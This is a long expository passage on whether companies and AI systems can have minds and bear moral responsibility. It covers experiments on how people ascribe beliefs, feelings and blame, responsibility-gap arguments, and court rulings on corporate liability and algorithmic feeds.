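The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz showed people ten sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that sentences about beliefs, intentions and decisions averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while sentences about experiences such as joy and pain averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will ascribe thoughts and plans to a company but not conscious experience.

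They then tested whether adding the word "feeling" made a sentence sound worse. It did, by more than three points, but Sytsma and Machery noticed that the sentences also differed in another way. Knobe and Prinz had said what Acme was upset about only in the version without "feeling". Sytsma and Machery reversed this, and later ran a test in which "feeling" was the only difference:

| Researchers | Sentence without "feeling" | Score | Sentence with "feeling" | Score |
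|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Prinz | Acme regrets its recent decision | 6.1 | Acme is feeling regret | 2.8 |
| Knobe and Prinz | Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling | 5.3 | Acme is feeling upset | 1.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery | Acme regrets | 3.2 | Acme is feeling regret about its recent decision | 3.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery | Acme is upset | 3.0 | Acme is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling | 3.9 |
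| Sytsma and Machery | Acme is depressed | 4.1 | Acme is feeling depressed | 4.0 |

The reversed sentences are weak evidence because "Acme regrets" sounds unfinished and would sound just as odd about a person. The last row reports a fairer test, in which 48 students read a story before rating the sentence. In the story, a stockbroker defines depression as slowing down after a setback to reflect on one's mistakes, and says that Acme does this when its cash runs low. The word "feeling" made no detectable difference to their ratings. But with so few students, the study had only about a three-in-four chance of detecting even a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

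The broader contrast between thoughts and experiences did replicate. When Sytsma and Machery gave the original ten sentences to 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh, the sentences about beliefs and plans scored between 5.6 and 6.5, and those about experiences scored between 1.6 and 4.0. But they dispute the explanation. A company can't smile, cry or lie awake at night, so people may reject "Acme is experiencing great joy" for much the same reason that they reject "Acme is eating a burrito", which scored 1.2, without having any view about the company's inner life.

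Knobe and Prinz also asked people about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. People were fairly willing to say that the chair could feel happy or sad (5.6), but not that Acme could (1.8), so they evidently don't think feelings require a body of flesh. In *Scientific American*, Knobe describes later research in which people ascribed mental states to God and to Google in exactly the same pattern. God doesn't consist of other agents, so this result counts against one possible explanation, that people deny feelings to anything that does. Knobe writes that nobody has yet proposed a theory that covers all these cases.

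The reluctance to ascribe feelings varies by place and by company. Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found it in Hong Kong too, but the difference between groups and individuals was smaller there than among Americans. People ascribe a more human-like mind to a discount store if they read that its staff readily express their emotions and want customers to feel cared for.

These results fit List's view that companies are agents, which doesn't assume that they feel anything. They are harder to reconcile with Leffler's view that a state is truly mental only if its owner could experience it, because ordinary speakers seem willing to say that a company believes something while doubting that it feels anything. Leffler could reply that these speakers are using "believes" loosely. The ratings can't rule this out, because a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. For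 example, people would probably rate "The bond market is nervous" as natural, though even Pettit takes it to be a metaphor.

### Whether people mean the company or its members

Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, asked more directly what people think a group wants or knows. They recruited 116 students and faculty outside a dining hall at Yale and gave them eight short stories. In one, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members love punk and hate classical music, others have the opposite tastes, and the association settles on classic rock. Some participants judged whether the association preferred classic rock to every other kind of music, while others judged whether any member did, or whether each member did.

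On average, people agreed that the group had the preference but not that any member had it. They responded the same way to similar stories, such as one about an organisation that knows how to build a space shuttle although nobody in it understands every part. Other stories produced the opposite result. In one, the members of an organisation that campaigns against the death penalty all enjoy American history, so they form a separate historical society with the same membership. People were more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the historical society did.

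At least for ordinary speech, this is good evidence against Quinton's view that we ascribe attitudes to a group only as an indirect way of ascribing them to its members. If "the association prefers classic rock" were shorthand for what the members prefer, people should have rejected it. The association's choice also resembles that of the three managers whose company launches a feature most of them oppose, which suggests that people can accept a gap between a group's attitudes and its members' without training in voting theory.

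People do sometimes use sentences about groups as shorthand, though. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which people agreed that a fraternity "got drunk" if each member had got drunk as a member. An individualist can also say that "the association prefers classic rock" only reports what the association chose, much as a visitor might say that a restaurant "prefers" cash.

A skeptic about group minds could also reply by comparing groups to fictional characters. When we say that Sherlock Holmes believed the butler was lying, we don't mean that Arthur Conan Doyle or anyone else believed it, yet Holmes doesn't exist. The experiment therefore refutes the simpler view that we are always talking about a group's members, but not Moen's view that groups are useful fictions.

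### Brain activity when people think about companies

People might say "the company believes" while thinking about the company quite differently from how they think about a person. To look for such a difference, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they read statements in three versions. For example, a man named George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was falling in one version, United Food Corp. was sure of it in another, and statistics showed it in the control.

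Some brain regions tend to be more active when people think about what someone else believes or wants. These regions were more active for both Hailwood and the company than for the statistics, and the researchers found no significant difference between Hailwood and the company. They got a similar result when they avoided words like "believes" and asked participants to predict behaviour, for example whether Hailwood or United Food would recall contaminated asparagus or cover it up.

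The study had only 19 participants, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Jenkins and colleagues also admit that participants may have been imagining the company's managers. They think this is less likely because the statements about companies mentioned no individuals and the Yale participants had distinguished groups from their members.

Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman (2014), in *Are corporations people too?*, likewise found very similar brain activity when people judged the actions of companies and of individuals. According to Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015), the experiment had 40 participants, some of whom read about good acts such as donating money, neutral ones such as buying a printer, and bad ones such as breaking the law. A control group read descriptions of random nouns. Emotional responses differed more, with bad acts provoking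 stronger negative feelings when a company did them and good acts provoking stronger positive feelings when a person did. Even a company's neutral acts produced brain activity closer to the pattern for bad acts than for good ones.

Neither experiment could show that companies have minds, because the scans are evidence about how readers think, and readers can think about minds that don't exist. The same brain regions responded to George Hailwood, who is as imaginary as United Food Corp.

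### Anger without sympathy

Across the four experiments in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014), Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that participants ascribed intentions to companies but not pain, and felt anger at companies that did wrong but no sympathy for companies that were wronged. This pattern would be expected if people believe that companies can plan but not suffer. Differences in how capable of experience participants thought the victim was statistically accounted for the differences in sympathy.

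The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* describes a comparison in which a crime forces either a company or an individual entrepreneur into bankruptcy. People felt more sympathy for the entrepreneur. If they had been treating the company simply as a collection of people, it should have attracted at least some of the sympathy they would feel for its staff, who would presumably lose their jobs.

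The pattern fits Leffler's claim that we don't owe companies the type of moral concern we owe human beings. But sympathy is an unreliable guide to who can suffer, since people also feel little for fish. Rai and Diermeier also found exceptions to the pattern, as senior executives and people who read about Google in human terms ascribed more experience to companies. Executives may think of colleagues, or of themselves, when they imagine a company in trouble. This seems a likelier explanation than that they know companies well enough to notice something others miss.

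Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* discusses experiments by Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan in which participants seemed to see companies as more like insects than people. An insect can pursue food without much of an inner life, and few people mourn one. The comparison explains people's lack of sympathy for companies better than their anger at them, since people blame companies but don't usually blame a wasp for stinging them.

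### Blame when a company has many parts

*Consequences of Perceiving Organization Members as a Unified Entity* found that people are more attracted to organisations that seem unified, but also blame them more when a member does wrong.

In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein (2026) tested whether a complicated structure protects a company from blame. In March 2025 they gave 802 American adults a made-up news story about illegal tax evasion involving a financial company, Fincorp. Fincorp evaded the tax itself in one version, through a subsidiary in another, and through a joint venture with other firms in the most complicated version.

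| | Fincorp alone | Through a subsidiary | Through a joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for Fincorp (1 to 5) | 4.62 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Blame for the other firms (1 to 5) | none involved | 4.31 | 3.94 and 3.80 |
| Fincorp planned and controlled it (1 to 7) | 6.48 | 5.82 | 5.53 |
| Hard to tell who was responsible (1 to 7) | 2.18 | 3.04 | 3.59 |

People blamed Fincorp less as the structure grew more complicated, even when they read that the tax authority was investigating Fincorp itself. They also rated the tax evasion slightly less serious in the joint-venture version than when Fincorp acted alone (3.85 versus 4.11 out of 5).

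Knight and Goldstein conclude that blame shrinks overall instead of moving to the other firms. Their figures show that each firm in the complicated versions got less blame, on average, than Fincorp got on its own. But people were then blaming two or three firms, and blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The lower ratings may also be partly reasonable, because a company with a stake in a joint venture often has less control than one that acts alone. The worry is that a company could add a few subsidiaries, keep control, and still be blamed less.

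Interpretivists already had trouble with firms too secretive for outsiders to predict. Fincorp raises the same problem, because readers attributed less planning and control to it when its structure was harder to follow.

### Outrage at algorithms that discriminate

People may also react differently when a company's software causes the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based a story on a recruitment tool that Amazon had developed and scrapped. In the story, a technology company hires almost no women because the first stage of its selection process rates them lower than men. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and half read that a self-learning algorithm did.

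The researchers analysed answers from 770 Americans, whose outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. They had started with 240 participants and found no statistically significant difference, so they recruited more. Adding people after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. However, the final difference was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, and the researchers found the effect in five more studies, including one with 1,503 people in Britain. It also appeared among Norwegian technology workers, including those who said they knew more about AI.

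Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged at an algorithm because they see less prejudice in it. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that the algorithm or the specialist was sexist or disliked women. The algorithm averaged 59 out of 100 and the specialist 75, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The causation could partly run the other way, if people who are already angry look for a bad motive. Yet 59 is above the middle of the scale, so either many people were willing to say that software dislikes women, or they used the words to mean that it treated women badly.

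A later conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), points in the opposite direction. It reports four studies, with 1,252 people, in which participants saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is hard to dismiss as a disagreement between rival labs. The reduced outrage has more published support, but people evidently don't have a settled view of whether software can be prejudiced.

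People's reactions may also depend on the type of harm. In stories where someone is physically hurt, people have tended to judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. They might therefore react differently to a lawsuit about an app's effect on teenagers' health than to one about biased hiring.

People were less likely to hold the employer responsible, or to think it legally liable, when an algorithm discriminated. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did, so people weren't just being lenient towards firms that use software. But a lower rating for the company doesn't show that the blame moved to the algorithm. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they blame the software, the company that used it and the company that made it, and then vary how human the software seems.

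Some evidence suggests that people's reactions to an algorithm depend partly on who made it. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were more outraged when the hiring algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexism. The algorithm's ratings of women were the same either way, so these participants seem to have treated it partly as an instrument of the people who built it.

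## Arguments about where responsibility for the harm lies

On 6 March 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. It capsized, killing almost two hundred people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and nobody checked them. List reports that an inquiry found the ferry company very sloppy and its safety procedures terrible. But prosecutors could convict the company of manslaughter only by proving that someone senior enough to represent it was guilty. The trial of the company and several of its staff ended in 1990 without a conviction.

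Pettit uses the case to argue that the blame each person deserves can add up to less than the harm seems to call for. The sailor who fell asleep did wrong, but he hardly seems to deserve the blame for almost two hundred deaths. The managers ran the company badly, but none of them left the doors open, and each could say that checking was somebody else's job. In a passage that Bhargava and Velasquez quote, Pettit says that individuals will often be "blamelessly ignorant" of how their contributions affect what a company does. Philosophers call this shortfall in blame a responsibility gap, and Pettit and List think we could have closed it here by holding the company itself responsible for its procedures.

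List adopts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap occurs when three conditions hold:

1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. This is an entity that can act but that we don't treat as responsible.
2. No one else is fully responsible for what it did.
3. If a normal human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and earthquakes, which aren't anyone's actions. The word "fully" in the second allows for a gap even if the sailor was partly to blame. The third excludes bad luck, such as a freak wave that no captain could have foreseen. The definition also covers cases that few people worry about. Himmelreich acknowledges that there is a responsibility gap when a dog bites a postman even though its owner took every sensible precaution.

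On this definition, whether the ferry disaster left a responsibility gap depends on what the company was. An individualist, who denies that companies act, will say the first condition is not met, but still has to explain why the blame left for individuals seems so small. A realist who thinks the company was fit to be blamed will say the gap exists only as long as we refuse to blame the company.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

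Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create gaps in responsibility too. He starts from how we assign responsibility for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down her house, she is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manufacturer transfers control of a product, and responsibility for it, by giving the user instructions that describe what it will do.

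A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that tracks traffic and adjusts where it waits. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In a more worrying example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

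Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody has enough control over what these machines do. He thinks society can't realistically be expected to give them up, and therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer or an operator, although he thinks responsibility gaps can still arise when everyone involved has been diligent. He doesn't develop the point, but an example supports it. A firm that stores fireworks beside a school can't predict when they will catch fire or which child they will burn. We would still blame the firm, because it could foresee the danger and chose to run the risk. Similarly, engineers who reward a feed for watch time can't predict which videos it will show a particular teenager, but they can expect it to show some teenagers videos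 that keep them awake.

Matthias accepts part of this. He says in a note that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the delay. A parent might not care much about the distinction. If the company should never have released the feed in that form, it is a weak defence to say that nobody could have predicted the two-hundredth video.

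### Whether any responsibility is missing

Bhargava and Velasquez think the idea of a shortfall is confused, because a bad event doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility that we must assign to someone. If everyone at the ferry company has received the blame they deserve, there is no more to give out, however many people died.

Himmelreich's definition doesn't require a fixed amount, though Bhargava and Velasquez are right that there isn't one. It compares the actual case with one in which a single person did the same thing. Suppose one man had owned, managed and sailed the ferry, and had been as careless as the whole company was. We would blame him severely. Bhargava and Velasquez could reply that he would deserve it, because he would have been more careless than any of the real employees. The two sides would then disagree about whether a company's carelessness can be worse than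 that of everyone in it, which again raises the question of whether the company is an agent.

There may also be a guilty person whom investigators failed to find. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and control that lies in the wrong place. The Facebook papers leaked in 2021 show why the first part matters. Stepanov's memo revealed that Zuckerberg had turned down a remedy for the spread of false stories because it might reduce engagement. Without the memo, an outsider might have thought that the stories spread without anyone deciding anything. But better records won't close every gap, since they may show only that dozens of people each made a small and reasonable decision.

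People who complain of a responsibility gap may be complaining about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A mother may want someone to blame for her daughter's sleepless nights, or she may mainly want an explanation that nobody at the company can give her. A fine would help with the first but do very little about the second. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body that relies on software, and engineers may not realise that preventing a certain harm was part of their job.

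The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that the gaps need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. This objection is mostly about the word "gap". Königs could instead say that machines sometimes do harm for which nobody deserves blame, and that we can live with this as we live with accidents. Whether we can live with it probably depends on how often it happens and whether anyone compensates the victims.

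### Three ways for a person to be responsible

An obvious objection to blaming companies or software is that people are behind what both do. List's answer is that causing something isn't the same as being responsible for it. A clerk who files a form may unknowingly help a company do something terrible, and as the voting results show, a company can even act on a judgement that none of its members shares. For AI, he compares the people behind it to parents, who do a great deal to shape their children but aren't normally held responsible for what those children do as adults.

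List argues that people are responsible for what a company or an AI system does only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager or representative who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion | An operator who does the same |
| Authorising | A director, board member, owner, shareholder or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
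| Designing | A founder, policy maker or institutional designer | A creator, manufacturer, software designer or policy maker |

He sees no reason to expect that these people's responsibility will always match the harm. But he warns against concluding that any remaining responsibility must belong to the company or the machine. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which hardly anyone is responsible, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must be capable of moral judgement, have access to the relevant information and control its choices.

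List thinks that well-organised companies can meet these conditions. A reviewer of his article suggested that a company responds to moral reasons only because the people in it do. List replies that this may be true, but that it only matters whether the company as a whole responds, not how. He sees nothing about electronics that would prevent an AI system from meeting the same conditions, though in 2021 he thought existing systems didn't.

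Bhargava and Velasquez object that defenders of corporate responsibility can't explain when a company has an excuse. If it turned out that an agent planted in BP by a foreign government had caused the oil spill, BP would no longer seem responsible, although its capacities would be the same. They also imagine a Mafia boss who plans to shoot a rival at a wedding, but the toddler in his arms shoots the rival first with a gun the child thinks is a toy. The boss wanted the man dead and the toddler isn't to blame, but the boss hasn't murdered anyone. Likewise, a company is to blame only if its aims or procedures caused the harm in the right way.

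This demand is fair, and the ferry company seems to meet it. Its own procedures allowed a ship to sail without anyone checking the doors. If a saboteur had opened the doors at sea, the procedures would have been just as bad but might have had nothing to do with the deaths.

### Excusing the machine but not the company

Hakli and Mäkelä hold that neither groups nor robots control themselves well enough to be responsible. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees with them about machines but not about companies.

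His argument depends on a distinction between two ways of interfering with someone. Suppose X wants Z to suffer. In the first case, X watches Y and will step in only if Y is about to do something that spares Z. If Y steals Z's savings because she wanted to anyway, she may still be responsible. In the second case, X secretly manipulates Y's beliefs and desires so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Here we excuse Y, even though she does what she wants.

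Courtenage compares a machine to Y in the second case, because its designers decide what it aims at and how it weighs its options. For example, a program that engineers built to sort faces into liars and non-liars can't decide that the method is worthless and stop. A company's founders design it too, but its members have wills that the founders didn't design, and those members can change the company's aims. He thinks only total manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility, and the founders' influence is never total.

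Courtenage argues that engineers' freedom to change a machine's aims doesn't make the machine free, because the engineers aren't part of it. Letting the machine choose at random doesn't make it free either, since its designers chose to make it do so. And if it rewrites its own code, it does so by standards they gave it. He allows a possible exception for a machine with a very general design. If engineers told a robot only to make people happy and left it to learn how, their influence might be weak enough for the robot to count as free.

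That exception makes responsibility a matter of degree, and Courtenage doesn't specify the threshold. Today's feeds are far from it, since managers set their targets. He also deliberately leaves open how much blame the engineers deserve if the feed is excused. The comparison with manipulation doesn't settle this. We normally blame the manipulator when we excuse the person who was manipulated, but X wanted Z to suffer, whereas the engineers may have wanted only to keep people entertained.

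Courtenage thinks a company's members give it freedom, but Bhargava and Velasquez think the members take it away. They also warn against using companies as a model for AI. Pettit supports blaming companies partly because blame gives shareholders an incentive to watch the managers more closely. An AI system has no members who could respond to blame by watching one another. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to hold a driverless car responsible for killing someone, since infecting it with a computer virus would achieve about as much as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They conclude that the law's treatment of companies may be a precedent for giving robots a legal status, as a European Parliament report suggested in 2017, but has no bearing on whether a robot can deserve blame.

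### A rule for high-stakes systems

List proposes that regulators should allow an autonomous AI system to make high-stakes decisions only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. He proposes a similar rule for powerful companies, which would have to show that they have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. Both might also need enough money or insurance to pay for any harm. The aim is to stop people from handing a risky decision to a machine and then escaping punishment by saying "the algorithm did it". Society would have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. List's examples are mostly medical, financial and military, so it isn't obvious that choosing videos for teenagers would qualify.

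List describes two ways to build a machine that behaves morally. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which would make it easier to check but require them to state the rules precisely. Or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgement but make it harder to verify. List discusses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one on an aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct a machine's decision after an accident. Where moral machines are unrealistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators, which would give them a reason to make their systems safe and buy insurance.

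In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva argues against both halves of the rule. Nobody knows how to build a moral machine, and people could die while we wait for one. Doctors already injure and misdiagnose many patients. If a program diagnosed illness more accurately than they do, it would be odd to ban it because it couldn't reason about right and wrong. Regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

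Da Silva also thinks that transferring liability is unfair. List worries that the people around an AI system may not be fully responsible for what it does, but proposes making some of them fully liable. Da Silva replies that this gives them too much responsibility. The law already holds food producers strictly liable, but a batch of bad milk does far less damage than a mistaken military strike. He also doubts that anyone is the natural person to hold liable. Directors agreed to answer for their company and have some control over it. But once an adaptive medical program is on the market, its programmers may lose contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. If we choose the company that developed the program, he says, we are applying ordinary corporate responsibility and don't need a special rule for AI.

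Da Silva instead suggests no-fault insurance, at least for medicine. A fund would compensate injured patients, and nobody would have to accept liability for something that wasn't their fault.

These objections are weaker against feeds than against medical software, because a company that runs a feed continues to retrain the software, measures the results and can switch it off. It also earns money from every extra minute people watch. A reviewer suggested to List that the law could treat a company's AI somewhat as it treats an employee. If the AI acted unreasonably while advancing the company's purposes, the company would be liable, whether or not the AI was a moral agent. That rule would identify whoever runs the feed as liable, without a search for a natural candidate. No-fault insurance would pay the victims, but it would give the company little reason to change the feed unless its premiums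 rose with the harm.

### Who might escape blame

Pettit and his critics both fear that people will get away with wrongdoing. Pettit argues that if we never hold companies responsible, people will set up companies to do harm and divide the work so that nobody does enough to deserve full blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that those people would be to blame for deliberately setting up such a company. That is a good answer for deliberate schemes, but it doesn't cover the ferry company, which nobody set up to do harm.

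Velasquez worries that if prosecutors can settle for punishing the company, the managers who did wrong may never face justice, and the next managers will have little to fear. Much of the punishment falls on employees, customers and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Pettit would say that punishing shareholders leads them to supervise managers better. The business ethicist John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, agrees that this may work but calls it unjust, because it punishes people in order to make them control others.

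A similar worry about software is that a company will let its algorithm take the blame. Bhargava and Velasquez think the cases differ because a company acts through people, who can hide behind it, whereas an AI agent acts by itself, and the people who built it remain responsible for having built it. This distinction does not fit a feed well, because people at the company keep adjusting the weights, reading the test results and deciding which version to release. A harmful recommendation may therefore depend heavily on a recent human decision. In experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people were less likely to hold an employer responsible when an algorithm had discriminated, so a company can benefit from describing its managers' choices as the algorithm's.

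In principle, we can blame both the company and its managers, since blame for one does not reduce what the other deserves. List treats corporate responsibility as additional to individual responsibility, and one of his reviewers suggested barring people guilty of bad conduct from their profession. But investigators run out of time and money, and a large payment from the company may be enough to make them stop.

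### Applying the roles to a feed

Suppose a video app notices that a fifteen-year-old lingers on clips about loneliness. Over several months it shows her thousands of them, often late at night, and she becomes seriously depressed. Suppose also that the feed really did cause this, which would be hard to prove. At least five people might be responsible on List's account:

| Person | Role | Probably shares the blame if | Probably doesn't if |
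|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who made watch time the target | Designing | She saw in a test that lonely teenagers got more and more such clips, and kept quiet | She did ordinary checks, and they showed nothing wrong |
| Head of product | Enacting | He read the test results and launched the feed anyway | The results never reached him, and he had no reason to ask for them |
| Board member | Authorising | She approved a plan to attract teenagers after hearing a warning about them | Executives hid the warning from her |
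| Shareholder | Authorising | He controlled enough votes to choose the directors, and pressed them to ignore the warning | He owns a few shares through a pension fund |
| Regulator | Authorising | She had the evidence and the power to act, and did nothing | The company gave her false figures |

If the head of product read the results and launched the feed anyway, there may be little responsibility left for the company itself. He knew about the danger, could have prevented it and chose not to. We don't need to hold the company responsible to find someone to blame, though doing so might still help decide who should pay for the girl's treatment.

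The case is harder if the knowledge was spread across the company. Perhaps the engineers knew that the feed gave some teenagers an ever narrower stream of clips but did not know that this was harmful, while researchers knew from surveys that such streams make lonely teenagers feel worse but believed that the feed rarely produced them. Each team did its job well, and neither saw the other's results. A single person who knew both facts and released the feed anyway would have been to blame. So unless someone else was fully responsible, the case meets Himmelreich's definition.

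This case gives the strongest argument for blaming the company. No individual had the information, but the company had reasonable access to it, since both reports were on its computers. It could also have changed the feed. If it had a safety committee with the power to stop a launch, it could have treated the harm as a reason not to go ahead. Under List's conditions, the company would then bear the remaining responsibility. An individualist will look for someone who should have made the two teams share their results, and will often find one. But the chief executive who separated the teams may have done so when the app had no teenage users, and may have retired long ago.

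If nothing in the company could treat harm to a teenager as a reason against a launch, the company fails List's first condition, and no one bears the remaining responsibility. It would be strange for a company to escape blame by never setting up a safety committee. List's rule would prevent this, because such a company would not be allowed to operate where the stakes are high. Without that rule, we would have to blame the people who chose to run the company that way, if we could identify them.

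The algorithm bears none of the remaining responsibility in either case, because neither the ranker nor its training process can judge that a recommendation is wrong. Even if the two together form an agent, it would be more like a dog that bites a postman than like a head of product, because it can cause harm but can't be morally responsible for it.

Finally, suppose that nobody could have known about the danger, even by putting together everything in the company's records. A person choosing clips for this girl by hand would probably have noticed, after the first few hundred, that something was wrong, but the company had decided to run a feed that nobody watches in that way. If it could have foreseen what might go unnoticed in such a feed, then it, or the people who made the decision, may be to blame. If it couldn't have, no one is to blame, and the only question left is who pays for the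 girl's treatment. Under strict liability the company would pay, while under a scheme like the one Da Silva suggests for medicine, a fund would.

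## Court rulings on companies and their algorithms

Before a court can hold a company responsible for harm, it needs a rule for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Legal systems use different rules, so a company may be guilty under one and innocent under another.

### When an employee's act is the company's act

In most civil cases, an employer is liable for wrongs that any employee commits while doing the job. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, his employer has to compensate her, even if it trained him carefully. American federal courts apply much the same rule to crimes. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose freight managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

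English criminal law has traditionally been narrower. It attributed a crime to a company only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind" was guilty, which is why the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise failed. In a 1971 case, a Tesco supermarket had advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because the store manager hadn't checked the shelves. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he was too junior for his mistake to count as Tesco's. This rule favours large companies, because in a small shop the person who checks the shelves is probably the owner, whose mistakes do count as the company's.

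Some legislatures have since let courts judge the organisation itself. Under a British law of 2007, courts can convict a company of manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross failure that caused a death. Prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty director. In Australia, federal prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged the crime. The Australian rule is close to Hess's idea that a company's commitments can lie in its unwritten practices.

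Courts also have to decide what a company knows when its teams know different things, like the engineers and researchers at the video app. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew. Under that rule, the app's owner would know what both teams knew. Other American courts have been reluctant to combine the separate knowledge of innocent employees into a guilty intention. An individualist could support adding up knowledge as a useful fiction, because it gives companies a reason to make their teams talk to each other.

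### Whose choice a ranking is

These rules assume that an employee acted. No employee picks the next video in a feed, so courts have had to ask whose choice the ranking is. In the United States, this question usually arises under the First Amendment, because a state has less power to regulate a feed if the feed is the company's own speech.

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited large platforms' power to remove posts or move them down the feed. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects a platform that compiles other people's speech and leaves out messages it would rather exclude. She thought Facebook and YouTube did this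 when their feeds applied their content rules. In a footnote, she left open whether the First Amendment also protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, "without any regard to independent content standards".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished between kinds of algorithms in a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She thought that if people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm simply carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each person whatever it "thinks the user will like". She also asked whether any human being would have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine which posts were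 hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, had similar doubts and noted that platforms may not know which factors their algorithms use.

Barrett's first example fits the instrument view, since people choose what the software removes. In her last example, people supply a word and most of its meaning comes from the software, which is more like giving an employee a vague instruction. An employer can be liable for what the employee does with that instruction, but this doesn't mean the employee's acts express the employer's opinions. The delivery company, for example, has to pay for the driver's crash even though the crash doesn't express a view.

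Judges in several states have taken up the exception in Kagan's footnote. In October 2024, the attorneys general of fourteen states sued TikTok over harm to young users. In *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss such cases. Illinois claimed that TikTok's recommender aims only at engagement and ignores what a video is about, and the judge ruled that *Moody* had explicitly left out such claims. A New York judge said the state's complaint concerned the user's editorial choices, not TikTok's. In North Carolina, the judge thought a reasonable person could see the feed as reflecting the user's choices rather than the creative expression of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

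None of these judges found that TikTok's feed works this way, because at that stage of a lawsuit the judge assumes that the complaint is true and decides only whether the state would then have a case. Courts in some other states avoided the question by holding that the claims were about features such as endless scroll, or that the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that knowingly misleads its customers.

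Zhao defends the rulings with a test based on the two main things engineers control, the ranker's data and its objective function. Suppose the data contain only likes, shares and viewing histories, with nothing about the videos themselves, and the objective is engagement. An engineer who hates football couldn't pass on that opinion through the ranker, because the data don't identify which videos are about football.

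Perhaps few real feeds are that simple. Zhao cites the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who think that almost no algorithm falls within the exception, and another post on The Volokh Conspiracy expresses doubt that anyone runs the kind of algorithm Barrett described. TikTok said in 2020 that its recommendations take account of captions, sounds and hashtags. If they still do, Illinois may struggle to prove its allegation.

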